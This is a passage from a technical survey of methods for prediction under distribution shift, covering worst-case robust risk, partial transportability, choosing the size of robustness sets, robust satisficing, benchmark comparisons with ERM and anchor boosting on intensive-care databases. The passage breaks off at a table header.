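1. Compare the averages and covariances of the inputs in each environment with those in the reference environment. The differences give the seen directions, and the directions perpendicular to all of them are unseen.
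2. Estimate β^S by running anchor regression with a very large γ and keeping only the part of the result in the seen directions. If the environments differ in their spread as well as their averages, use DRIG instead.
3. Split the expected future shifts into seen and unseen directions. If nothing is known about them, treat every unseen direction as one that may shift.
4. Compute C_ker from C and the estimate of β^S.
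5. Minimise the sum of the three terms, with the average squared error in the reference environment as the first.

If every environment is shifted, one of them can serve as the reference, preferably the one whose inputs vary least. The guarantee then covers only targets that are shifted versions of that environment.

The last step is easy because the sum is convex, but the first can be difficult. In a finite sample, every input's average differs slightly between hospitals, so every direction appears to have shifted a little. The modeller has to know how many real shift directions there are, or discard the small differences as noise. Kostin and colleagues prove that the predictor converges to the right one as the data grow, provided the estimates in the earlier steps also converge.

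### Simulations and gene suppression

Kostin and colleagues ran simulations with 15 inputs and seven environments, one of them unshifted. The shifts in the other six environments covered six directions and left nine unseen. From the causal models that fit the training distributions, the researchers chose one that was especially unfavourable to ordinary least squares (OLS).

When the test shifts stayed within the directions seen in training, the error of OLS rose steadily with their strength, while the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off. When the test shifts also included two unseen directions, all the errors rose linearly, but those of OLS and anchor regression rose much faster than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. These results confirm the theory under favourable conditions, since the methods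 received the correct shift strengths and the true model was close to the worst case.

The test on real data used gene-suppression experiments on cells from the human K562 line. Kostin and colleagues took 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with just 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. There were three training sets per target gene, or 84 in total.

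The test cells came from the same suppression experiment as the training cells, from experiments on the other two input genes, or both. Cells from the other two genes' experiments, which had shifts unseen in training, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. To vary the strength of the shifts, Kostin and colleagues first used only the cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its untreated average, then gradually added the others.

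With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When the share of unseen shifts was 33%, they were already worse than OLS, and the worst-case robust predictor was better than all three. Its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew as that share increased. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

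Anchor regression did worse than OLS, possibly because the inputs are correlated, as in the example where anchor regression put more weight on cholesterol. The three input genes all correlate with the same target, so they probably share information.

In theory, the worst-case robust risk of the worst-case robust predictor should grow with the unseen shift, so its stable error needs a different explanation. A predictor that ignores a gene has a stable error only if suppressing that gene hardly affects the target. Most of the suppressed genes therefore probably had little effect on the genes they helped to predict. Ignoring unseen inputs would work less well in data where they have strong effects.

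Kostin and colleagues used a strength of 50 for the shifts and set C_ker to 1 in every problem, instead of deriving it from a bound C. In the two-input example, a shift this strong would make the predictor ignore cholesterol. The team did not compare the method with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients, or with a model that leaves out the two genes that were never suppressed in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that anchor regression and DRIG lose their advantage when new directions appear, but weaker evidence that this particular method is needed to do better.

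### What the bound C does

The modeller cannot get C from the training data, because models with every value of α fit the data equally well. C has to come from another source, such as physiology or earlier trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The inputs should also be on comparable scales, since changing the units of one input changes its coefficient and therefore the meaning of C.

The choice of C_ker often matters more for the guarantee than for the predictor. At γ' = 4, the best slope on cholesterol is zero whether C_ker is 0.5, 1 or 2, but the worst-case robust risk is 3.8, 6.8 or 18.8 respectively. Under a weaker shift of γ' = 0.25, the best slope does depend on C_ker, at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for the same three values. A modeller who expects strong unseen shifts and cannot justify any value of C_ker can still abstain by setting the slope to zero, but cannot bound the risk. If C_ker is set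 to 1 and the true effect is 2, the risk at γ' = 4 can reach 18.8 rather than the guaranteed 6.8.

Kostin and colleagues consider their reliance on a linear model the main limitation of their work. In a nonlinear model, a shift larger than those seen in training can have an effect that the training data does not identify, even if the shift is in a direction seen in training. The researchers expect their results to extend to models that are linear in some hidden variables.

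### Partial transportability

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate similar bounds without assuming linearity. Their method needs a selection diagram, which is a causal graph in which the modeller has marked every mechanism that may differ between each training environment and the target. The bound is the highest risk that a given classifier can have at the target under any causal model that agrees with the diagram and the training distributions.

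Finding it requires a search over all such models, which is possible when the variables have only a few values. With one binary input and a binary outcome, the outcome can respond to the input in only four ways. It can always be 0, always be 1, copy the input or be its opposite. Combined with the input's two values, these give eight types of case, so a causal model is a set of eight probabilities. The training data and the diagram impose linear equations on these probabilities, and the risk is also linear in them, so standard software can find the maximum risk. In one such problem, a classifier had errors of about 11% and 6% in its two training environments and a worst-case error of 18% at the target.

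For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network. Networks for mechanisms that two environments share have the same parameters. The algorithm, Neural-TR, fits the networks to the training data while making the classifier's risk at the target as high as possible. A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses this to train a classifier:

1. Find the worst target for the current classifier and generate data from it.
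2. Add these data to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its largest risk over all the generated datasets, and repeat until the new worst target is hardly worse than the earlier ones.

With unlimited data, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case risk of all classifiers, given the diagram.

This classifier need not be causal. In one simulation, Jalaldoust and colleagues compared three classifiers with the following errors:

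| Inputs used | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and a variable with an unstable mechanism | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the outcome with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier's error would rise to about 90% on other target distributions that agree with the diagram. Causal Robust Optimization found the third classifier, whose worst-case error is about 5%. That figure depends on the diagram being right that the consequence's mechanism can't change. If it could change, the causal classifier would be the safest choice.

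Another test of Causal Robust Optimization used coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to recognise digits of five or more. The colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this relation to change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than the 50% of random guessing. Causal Robust Optimization had a worst-case error of about 25%.

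Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because only their method had access to the diagram. A classifier trained on greyscale copies of the images also had a worst-case error of 25%. Someone who already knows that colour is unreliable can remove it here, so the method seems more useful when it is not obvious which inputs to drop.

| | Worst-case robust risk | Partial transportability |
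|---|---|---|
| What the modeller must know | Directions and strength of future shifts, and a bound C | The causal graph and which mechanisms may change |
| Form of the relations | Linear | Any |
| Size of the changes | Limited by γ and γ' | Unlimited in the marked mechanisms |
| Changes to the outcome's own mechanism | Excluded | Allowed if marked |
| Result | A formula | A numerical search |

A modeller with measurements from many hospitals but no reliable graph would find the first approach easier to use. The second suits a well-understood system whose future shifts are hard to quantify.

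### Reducing the uncertainty with new data

Unlabelled data from the target can help when the outcome's own mechanism changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use a variable that the outcome affects in the same way everywhere. For example, suppose a blood test averages 1 in healthy patients and 3 in sick ones at every hospital. If it averages 1.5 among the patients with a certain blood pressure at a new hospital, a quarter of them must be sick. This estimate doesn't require diagnosing those patients, but the modeller has to find a test whose averages are stable across hospitals.

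The most direct remedy for unseen shifts in the inputs is to add a training environment in which those inputs shift. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their framework to choose the next experiment, by finding the causal model that would harm the current predictor most. In the two-input example, the obvious choice is a hospital whose patients eat a fattier diet. Enough outcomes from those patients would identify α. At γ' = 4, the smallest achievable robust risk would then be 1.8 if α = 1, 2.6 if α = 0 and 5 if α = −1, compared with 6.8 when α is unknown.

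## Choosing the size of the set

Each method so far needs a size, which may be the radius ρ or r of a ball, the cap M on a shift, or the strengths γ and γ'. If the set is too small, it leaves out the shift that occurs, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy by guarding against shifts that don't occur. The training data can settle only part of this choice, because a radius may have to cover both sampling error and a real shift.

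### Sampling error and real shifts

A sample of n training cases never matches the distribution P_train exactly, and a ball around the sample can allow for this error. It can also allow for a real change from P_train to P_test. The triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance W separates the two:

W(sample, P_test) ≤ W(sample, P_train) + W(P_train, P_test)

The distance between the sample and P_train shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a radius that covers only sampling error should shrink too, but the distance between P_train and P_test does not depend on n. For example, if patients at the test hospital eat more salt than those at the training hospital, training on a million patients instead of a hundred does not bring the two distributions closer.

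Most theory about the radius concerns sampling error, and setting the radius by it can undo the protection against shift. In the running example, a Wasserstein ball that moves only the readings gives slope 1 at r = 0.707. Suppose a modeller uses this radius with 100 patients and shrinks it in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. With 10,000 patients, the radius is 0.071 and the slope is about 1.93, leaving aside estimation noise. The risk at a hospital with A = 3 rises from 2 to 8.8.

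Even for sampling error alone, the radius is hard to set. Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that a small ball may exclude the true distribution, so that the robust risk is no longer an upper bound, while a large ball may give an extremely loose bound. They propose minimising a weighted average of the robust risk and the training loss, partly to avoid an elaborate choice of radius. For diet shifts, this only moves the problem. With weight t on the robust risk for a cap M, the average is

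(β − 2)² + 1 + tM(β − 1)²

which is the robust risk for a cap of tM. The modeller still has to choose t.

### Why the Wasserstein rate is slow in many dimensions

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved finite-sample guarantees for Wasserstein balls whose radius shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/max(2, d))

where d is the number of variables, including the outcome. With one input, d = 2, and four times as many patients halve the radius. With nine inputs, d = 10, and halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many.

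The rate is slow because the sample has to resemble the whole distribution. Moving P_train onto the sample means moving probability an average distance at least as large as the average distance from a random patient to the most similar patient in the sample. If ten variables each range from 0 to 1, cutting every range in half makes 1,024 cells, so a sample of 1,024 evenly spread patients has only one per cell on average. Halving the width of the cells again would take about a million patients to keep one per cell.

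A guarantee about a model requires only that the average losses of the allowed models be accurate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review several results that avoid the slow rate at which the radius would otherwise shrink. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* shows that a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for structured models such as linear ones. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy reach the same rate with a ball that need not contain P_train, only some distribution with the same best coefficients. Gao (2023) obtained finite-sample guarantees that do not depend on the dimension, using a measure of how well the allowed models can fit random noise.

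These radii still shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the results are about overfitting. Li and colleagues mention a recent exception, also from 2023, in which Azizian and colleagues allow a fixed radius and avoid the dependence on dimension.

### What a wrong size costs

In the running example, a simple formula gives the extra risk from choosing the wrong size. If the modeller assumes that E[A²] is at most M, the best slope is 1 + 1/(1 + M). The table gives the risk of four such slopes when the shift at the new hospital is smaller or larger than assumed.

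| Assumed cap M | Slope | No shift | E[A²] = 1 | E[A²] = 9 | E[A²] = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Infinity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest possible risk | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |

An unbounded set looks attractive here because slope 1 never has a risk above 2, whereas any finite cap can turn out to be too low. A modeller who would otherwise choose M = 9 also loses little by removing the cap, since the risk rises by 0.19 with no shift and by 0.1 under the worst shift that M = 9 allows. But slope 1 doubles the risk at an ordinary hospital. Someone confident that shifts stay below 1 would accept a risk there 0.75 higher than necessary, for protection they do not expect to need.

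Write E for the actual value of E[A²]. The excess over the lowest possible risk is

(E − M)² / [(1 + M)² · (1 + E)]

Assuming a shift of size M = 0 when the actual size is E = 9 adds 8.1 to the loss, while assuming M = 9 when E = 0 adds 0.81. More generally, if s < l, assuming size s when the actual size is l adds (1 + l)/(1 + s) times as much loss as assuming l when the actual size is s.

Overestimating the shift is therefore the cheaper mistake, but a cap between the two sizes limits the possible loss further. If E lies somewhere between s and l, the largest excess is smallest when

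1 + M = √[(1 + s)(1 + l)]

For a range from 1 to 9, this gives M ≈ 3.5 and a slope of 1.22, with an excess of at most about 0.15. The excess could reach 0.32 if the modeller assumed M = 9, and 1.6 if the modeller assumed M = 1. If the modeller cannot set an upper limit l, the formula gives a slope of 1 again.

How often strong shifts occur also matters to someone who cares about average performance. Suppose a share p of future hospitals has A = 3 and the others have no shift. Of the four slopes in the table, slope 2 has the lowest average risk if p is below 1/27, slope 1.5 if p is between 1/27 and about 1/4, and slope 1.1 if p is higher. Slope 1 never has the lowest average risk here, because it is the best of the four only under shifts stronger than A = 3.

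Overestimating the shift does this little harm only because the set has the right shape. If the Wasserstein ball that moves only the readings is too large, the fitted slope is 0, which is worse than OLS even at A = 3.

### Splitting the error at the target

Li and colleagues study the trade-off for more general models and losses. They bound the target error, which is a model's risk under P_test minus the lowest risk any allowed model has there. The ball uses the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Their result requires bounded data and a bounded loss that changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit.

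Let D be the distance between P_train and P_test. For the robust predictor, the bound is

target error ≤ L · max(D − r, 0) + Λ(r) + (J_train − J_test) + sampling error

Here max(D − r, 0) is the part of the shift that the ball does not cover. J_train and J_test are the lowest achievable risks under the two distributions and do not depend on the radius. The penalty Λ(r) is how much the worst case in the ball raises the risk of the best model for P_train.

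Apart from sampling error, the argument is short:

1. Let Q be the distribution in the ball closest to P_test. The robust predictor's risk under P_test exceeds its risk under Q by at most L · max(D − r, 0).
2. Its risk under Q is no higher than its robust risk, and no other model has a lower robust risk. The best model for P_train therefore has at least as high a robust risk.
3. The robust risk of that model is J_train + Λ(r) by definition. Subtracting J_test gives the bound.

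Earlier bounds typically only grew with the radius, so they could not reflect any benefit from a larger ball. In this bound, the uncovered part falls to zero as r approaches D, while the penalty grows. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension, although the constant factor can depend on the dimension.

The bound does not prove that DRO beats ERM. Setting r = 0 gives the bound for ERM, with L · D as its first term. Raising r by one unit removes at most L from that term, so it helps only if the penalty rises by less than L. In an example from Li and colleagues, all training data equal 1, all target data equal another number a, and a decision x between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − xz| on a data point z. DRO chooses x = 1 for every radius below 1, just as ERM does. The penalty rises by exactly L for each unit of r, so DRO's bound is never lower than ERM's. A larger radius can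 improve the bound only when the best training model's sensitivity to shifts is below L.

### Fixing a tolerated loss instead of a radius

Long and colleagues proposed an alternative called robust satisficing in 2023. The modeller names a loss τ that would be acceptable on the training data. The method then finds the model with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

R(β; P) ≤ τ + k · W(P, sample)

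The model's fragility, k, is the rate at which its risk may rise above the tolerated loss τ as the distribution P moves away from the training data. The condition covers all distributions, so it needs no radius. The tolerated loss can't be lower than ERM's training loss, and Long and colleagues suggest setting it a chosen percentage above that.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, note that a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world terms, whereas the target τ can be set to an anticipated cost. They prove that k never exceeds L. In their experiments, robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of τ than DRO was to the size of its set.

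A version for the running example can measure the shift by E[A²] instead of the Wasserstein distance. The condition becomes

(β − 2)² + 1 + E[A²] · (β − 1)² ≤ τ + k · E[A²]

It holds for every shift if the risk without a shift is at most τ and k is at least (β − 1)². The method therefore picks the slope β closest to 1 that keeps the risk without a shift at or below τ.

| Tolerated loss τ | Slope | Fragility k | Cap M with the same slope | Risk at A = 3 |
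|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.68 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 5.31 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1.81 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Infinity | 2 |

Accepting 10% more loss at ordinary hospitals nearly halves the risk at A = 3. Small departures from OLS add little loss at ordinary hospitals because the risk curve there is flat near its minimum.

Both methods produce the same slopes here, and Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result that this holds for a wide class of convex problems. The modeller starts from different information in each method. Li and colleagues' bound for robust satisficing replaces L · max(D − r, 0) with k · D, and replaces Λ(r) with the tolerance, the gap between τ and the lowest training loss. Robust satisficing therefore reduces the harm per unit of distance, whereas DRO subtracts r from the distance.

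In the one-point example, a tolerance of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If the target data equal 3, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM and DRO. If the data stay at 1, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for ERM and DRO.

### When each method is favoured

Li and colleagues compare the two methods when the modeller has partial information about the shift. If the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, that size can serve as the DRO radius. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set τ to the worst loss that the ERM model could have within that radius. The penalties are then the same apart from sampling error. The DRO radius covers the whole shift, while the robust satisficing bound still includes the term k · D, so DRO has the better bound.

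If the direction is known but the size is a guess, DRO takes the guessed distance as its radius, and τ is the ERM model's loss at the guessed target. Robust satisficing then has the smaller penalty, because DRO also protects against shifts in other directions. Robust satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guess is at most (1 − k/L) · D, which is half the true distance when k is half of L. If the guess is too high, the theory does not determine which method has the lower total. If the known direction is the worst one in the ball, however, DRO has the better bound unless the guess is far too low.

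A lower bound on the error does not ensure a lower error, so simulations are a useful check. Li and colleagues used a newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. It sells two products with an average demand of 50 each and has room for 105 units. A leftover unit costs 1. A missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. (They allowed only shifts in average demand, because an unrestricted order-1 Wasserstein ball would just return the ERM order.)

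With the correct size and 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which generally did worse than ERM. In the next test, the direction was known, the true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. The results depended on which product's demand rose:

- When it was mainly the second product, both methods could improve on ERM with a guess that was far too low, and robust satisficing could be the better of the two. With guesses that were too high, DRO did better than robust satisficing, but its losses rose as the guess grew.
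- When it was mainly the first product, robust satisficing deteriorated quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also became increasingly worse than ERM when the guess was much too high.

Both robust methods stock more of the second product because running out of it costs more. ERM already orders about 103 of the 105 units, so most of the extra stock has to replace stock of the first product, and choosing the right set size would not have fixed this.

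A simulation with ten shops shows that prices matter too. Demand rose, and the shops could order early or pay 30 per unit for emergency stock. When the guess was far too low, robust satisficing cost less than DRO. When the guess was too high and early orders cost 5 per unit, DRO overstocked and cost more than ERM. When early orders cost 20 per unit, DRO was more cautious and could cost less than robust satisficing.

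### Choosing γ in anchor regression

For anchor regression, the modeller can choose γ by deciding what share of environments to protect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues showed that, for jointly Gaussian data, the objective equals a quantile of the risk across environments. The risk at a given anchor value is σ² + μ², where the average error μ is Gaussian with mean zero. We can therefore write μ² as E[μ²] · Z² for a standard normal Z, and γ is the chosen quantile of Z².

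| Quantile of the risk | γ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 68% | 1 (pooled OLS) |
| 90% | 2.71 |
| 95% | 3.84 |
| 99% | 6.63 |

Suppose the diet shifts of many hospitals are Gaussian with variance 1. At γ = 3.84, the slope is 1.21, and 95% of hospitals have a risk below 1.79, compared with 2.21 for pooled OLS.

The quantile reading assumes that future hospitals come from the same distribution as the observed ones. It also fails when large shifts are rare. In the earlier example, 2% of hospitals have a large shift, but γ = 6.63 covers only shifts up to 36% of that size. When the anchor is a category such as the hospital, the reading also requires every hospital to have the same weight, however many patients it has.

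Small hospitals limit how strong the protection can be. An average over n_e patients contains noise, and a large γ penalises this noise along with the shift. Londschien shows that when all environments are the same size, the effective γ cannot exceed n_e. With ten patients per hospital and E[A²] = 1, even an infinite γ gives a slope of about 1.09 instead of 1.

The modeller can also choose γ by testing on held-out data, but has to hold out whole environments. Randomly held-out patients come from the same mix of hospitals as the training patients. Pooled OLS has the lowest average risk on that mix, so testing on those patients would lead the modeller to choose a γ of about 1.

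In the running example, one can leave out each of the three hospitals in turn and choose the γ with the lowest risk at the worst held-out hospital, which gives γ = 2. Refitting on all three hospitals then gives a slope of 1.43, whose risk at A = 3 is 2.98, well above the lowest possible value of 1.9. This procedure only tests γ on shifts like those of the held-out hospitals. If the modeller expects stronger shifts than the training data contain, it is better to hold out the most extreme environments and train on the milder ones.

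### A procedure

1. Write down a low and a high value for the shift, using unlabelled inputs from the target where possible. Keep any allowance for sampling error separate, and let only that part shrink as data accumulate.
2. Fit a model for each value and for one in between, and add the ERM model and, if the data identify it, the causal one.
3. Calculate the risk of each model under each shift, as in the table of wrong sizes.
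4. If removing the cap costs little on ordinary data, remove it. Otherwise, choose a size whose risk is acceptable at both ends of the range.
5. If the range is too wide to be useful, decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up and choose the most robust model within that budget.
6. Check the choice on held-out environments, and repeat the procedure when new inputs fall outside the assumed range.

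Some signs of a wrong size are visible before any outcomes arrive from the target:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Inputs at the target vary more than the cap allows | Too small |
| The risk in held-out environments rises steeply with their distance from the training average | Too small |
| The model predicts nearly the same value for everyone | Wasserstein ball too large |
| A handful of training cases have most of the weight in the worst case | Divergence ball too large |
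| Enlarging the set raises the ordinary risk but lowers the risk in no held-out environment | Too large |

A set with the wrong shape can also produce these signs. If the model hardly changes as the set grows, no radius will help. For example, the slope is 2 for every divergence ball around the unshifted hospital.

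## Testing whether the protection holds

A robust model's guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift, such as its direction, its strength or a mechanism it leaves unchanged. Tests in new environments can expose a false assumption before the model is used, if they include the kind of shift the model should withstand. Data from the place of use are often unavailable, as *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes, so the modeller usually has to build the test from existing records.

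### A test procedure

1. Divide whole environments, not individual cases, into three groups. Fit the model on the first group, choose its settings on the second, and keep the third for the final test.
2. Report the error in the worst test environment beside the average, for both the robust model and a well-tuned ERM model.
3. Increase the strength of the shift step by step, beyond what the set covers.
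4. Test shifts in new directions separately from shifts in directions that the training data covered.
5. Where there are enough labelled cases, train another model on the test environment's own data, to see how low the error could be there.

With only a few environments, one can leave out each in turn, choosing the settings again each time without it.

The next table applies the third step to the hospital example and gives the risk at new hospitals.

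| Model | Slope | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 | A = 3 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.6 | 1.16 | 1.52 | 2.60 | 4.40 | 6.92 |
| Anchor regression, for shifts up to 2 | 1.2 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wasserstein ball that is too large | 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 | 21.00 |
| Lowest possible risk | | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.94 |

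Pooled ERM has a lower risk than anchor regression until the shift reaches about 1.2. None of the training hospitals has a shift above 1, so a test on new patients from those hospitals would favour ERM.

Averages can also hide the difference. If 18 of 20 test hospitals have no shift and two have A = 3, ERM has a lower average risk than anchor regression (1.48 compared with 1.68) but a higher worst risk (4.40 compared with 2.00). In the ten-shop simulation by Li and colleagues, the ranking also depended on the measure. Robust satisficing generally had a lower 95th percentile of cost than DRO, but not always a lower average cost.

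However, the estimated risk in the worst environment is noisy. With Gaussian errors and 100 patients per hospital, each estimated risk has a standard error of about 14%. If 20 hospitals all have a true risk of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.3. Testing both models on the same patients removes some of this noise, and testing again on new patients from the hospital that appeared worst can confirm the result.

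Tuning on the test environments makes a method look better than it is. In the previous section, leaving out each training hospital in turn led to a slope of 1.43, which has a risk of 2.98 at A = 3. Someone who tuned on the hospital with A = 3 would report a risk of 1.9, and the apparent gain over pooled ERM would be 2.5 instead of 1.4.

The fourth step matters because gains in one direction can cancel losses in another. Take the example with cholesterol, and suppose that cholesterol has no effect on damage. The risks of pooled ERM and anchor regression are then:

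| Test | Pooled ERM | Anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure shifts by 2 (seen in training) | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Cholesterol shifts by 2 (unseen) | 5.16 | 5.64 |
| Average of the two | 3.88 | 3.72 |

Anchor regression does much better under the shift it was designed for and slightly worse under the other, although the methods are almost equal on average.

A robust model may also differ from its baseline in ordinary accuracy, which complicates the comparison. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses two measures. Relative robustness is the gain in accuracy under the shift over the baseline. Effective robustness is the gain over what standard models with the same ordinary accuracy achieve under the shift. Suppose standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy reach 70% under a shift, and those with 80% reach 55%. If a robust method turns a standard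 90% model into one with 80% ordinary accuracy and 65% under the shift, its effective robustness is 10 points, but its relative robustness is −5 points because the original model reached 70%.

Different failures produce different patterns:

| Result of the test | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Low error on new patients from the training hospitals, high error at new hospitals | The model relies on relations that differ between hospitals |
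| Error rises as steeply with the shift as ERM's | The set has the wrong shape |
| Error rises less steeply than ERM's but is too high at the strongest shifts | The set is too small |
| Error is high even without a shift | The set is too large, so the model ignores useful inputs |
| Lower error than ERM in seen directions, higher error in unseen ones | The guarantee does not cover the new directions |
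| Even a model trained on the environment's own data has a high error | Outcomes there are hard to predict |

Where the error rises steeply, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues can help to separate new inputs from a changed relation.

Testing at only one level of shift can be badly misleading. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports accuracy at eleven levels. ERM's accuracy fell only from 83% to 79% over the first four levels, but it was 15% at the last. IRM and VREx, a method that penalises differences in risk between environments, also ended at 15% to 16%. Stopping at the fourth level would have made all three look fairly robust.

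### Benchmarks against well-tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, which tests every method on the same seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings. DomainBed can choose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, on training domains left out one at a time, or on the test domain itself. The last is an optimistic reference, since a modeller would not normally have labels from the test domain. No specialised method clearly beat carefully tuned ERM.

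DomainBed is several years old and covers only images, but later comparisons on tabular data have reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Tianyu Wang et al., 2026), an enlarged version of Liu and colleagues' WhyShift benchmark, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and target data, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The robust methods did no better than standard ones. The model class and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the type of set or its radius.

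Namkoong, who co-wrote the benchmark, presented an analysis of 10,000 DRO models in a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, did far better than linear models and neural networks, and this difference was larger than the effect of the set. The set's effect also varied with the outcome being predicted, such as income or public health insurance. DRO was unreliable even when measured by accuracy in the US state where the model did worst, which is close to what DRO aims to improve.

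The first results of Liu and colleagues also show why ordinary validation cannot establish whether the protection holds. They compared every configuration's accuracy on the training population with its accuracy on the target. When the shift was from younger to older Californians, which mainly changed the inputs, accuracy on the training population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the target. It explained 19% from California to Puerto Rico, and only 4% for road accidents in California and Oregon. A modeller who chose a model by its validation accuracy in California would have learned very little about its accuracy in Puerto Rico or Oregon.

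*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives mean and worst scores on five other tabular datasets for methods that do not know the true groups. Their averages over the datasets were:

| Method | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| DRO with a CVaR set | 69.1 | 45.6 |
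| DRO with a chi-squared ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| DRO with a KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Averaged across datasets, the chi-squared ball raised the worst score by 3.1 points over the ERM network and by 1.8 over XGBoost, and lowered the mean score by 2 to 3 points. Results varied widely between datasets, and no ball was a safe default. Compared with the ERM network, the KL ball raised the worst score by 9.6 points on a dataset about online shoppers and lowered it by 9.4 on one about taxis.

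### Why reweighting may change nothing

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* seeks a theoretical explanation for such results. It covers a broad class of methods, including several forms of DRO, that repeatedly reweight the training cases.

A linear model with more parameters than training cases illustrates the problem. Suppose all its parameters start at zero and gradient descent trains it with squared loss. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever weights the cases have. Only one such combination fits every case exactly, so if training continues until the errors vanish, it ends at the same model whether the weights are equal, unequal or changing at every step.

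This argument does not apply to models that are too small or too strongly regularised to fit every case. It is consistent with the Waterbirds results, where group DRO needed regularisation to work well. It is a poor explanation for failures on large tabular datasets with many unpredictable outcomes, because a sensibly tuned model will not fit those outcomes perfectly.

### Nine intensive-care databases

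Hospital data offer a more realistic test of finite robustness. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) used 10 million observations from 400,000 patients in nine databases on three continents. They call their study the largest application of anchor regression to date. Earlier comparisons on intensive-care data had found little benefit from many other methods designed for new environments.

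They divided the databases into two groups. Six were "core" databases: one each from Amsterdam, Salzburg and Switzerland, two from different periods at a Boston hospital, and one from 207 hospitals across the US. The other three were likely to differ most and stayed out of training in the main tests:

- NWICU, from 12 hospitals around Chicago, which has sparser records;
- PICdb, from a Chinese children's hospital;
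- Zigong, from a Chinese hospital, which includes only patients with a suspected infection.

Models tested on one of the six core databases were trained on the other five, and models tested on the three unusual databases were trained on all six core ones. The tasks were to predict blood creatinine 24 hours ahead, blood lactate 4 hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and circulatory failure within 8 hours. The anchor was usually the database a patient came from.

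Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, a nonlinear version of anchor regression. Ordinary boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous trees have left. Anchor boosting repeats three steps:

1. To each patient's error, add γ − 1 times the average error in that patient's database.
2. Fit a small tree to these adjusted errors.
3. Choose the values in the tree's leaves that minimise the anchor regression objective, then add a fraction of the tree, typically a tenth, to the model.

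If γ = 4, a patient's error is 0.5 and the average error in the patient's database is 0.2, then the adjusted error is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. The next tree therefore puts more weight on correcting errors that a whole database shares. The third step adjusts all the leaves together, because changing one leaf can alter the average error in several databases.

The worst-case theorem for anchor regression does not extend to these trees. They still have a practical advantage under strong shifts, because a tree's prediction stays constant outside the range of the training data, while a linear model's keeps growing. The constant prediction is cautious, but it will be wrong if the true outcome also keeps growing.

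### How large the gains were

The next table lists the improvements that values of γ above 1 could bring over the same kind of model without the anchor penalty.

| Task | Model | Improvement |
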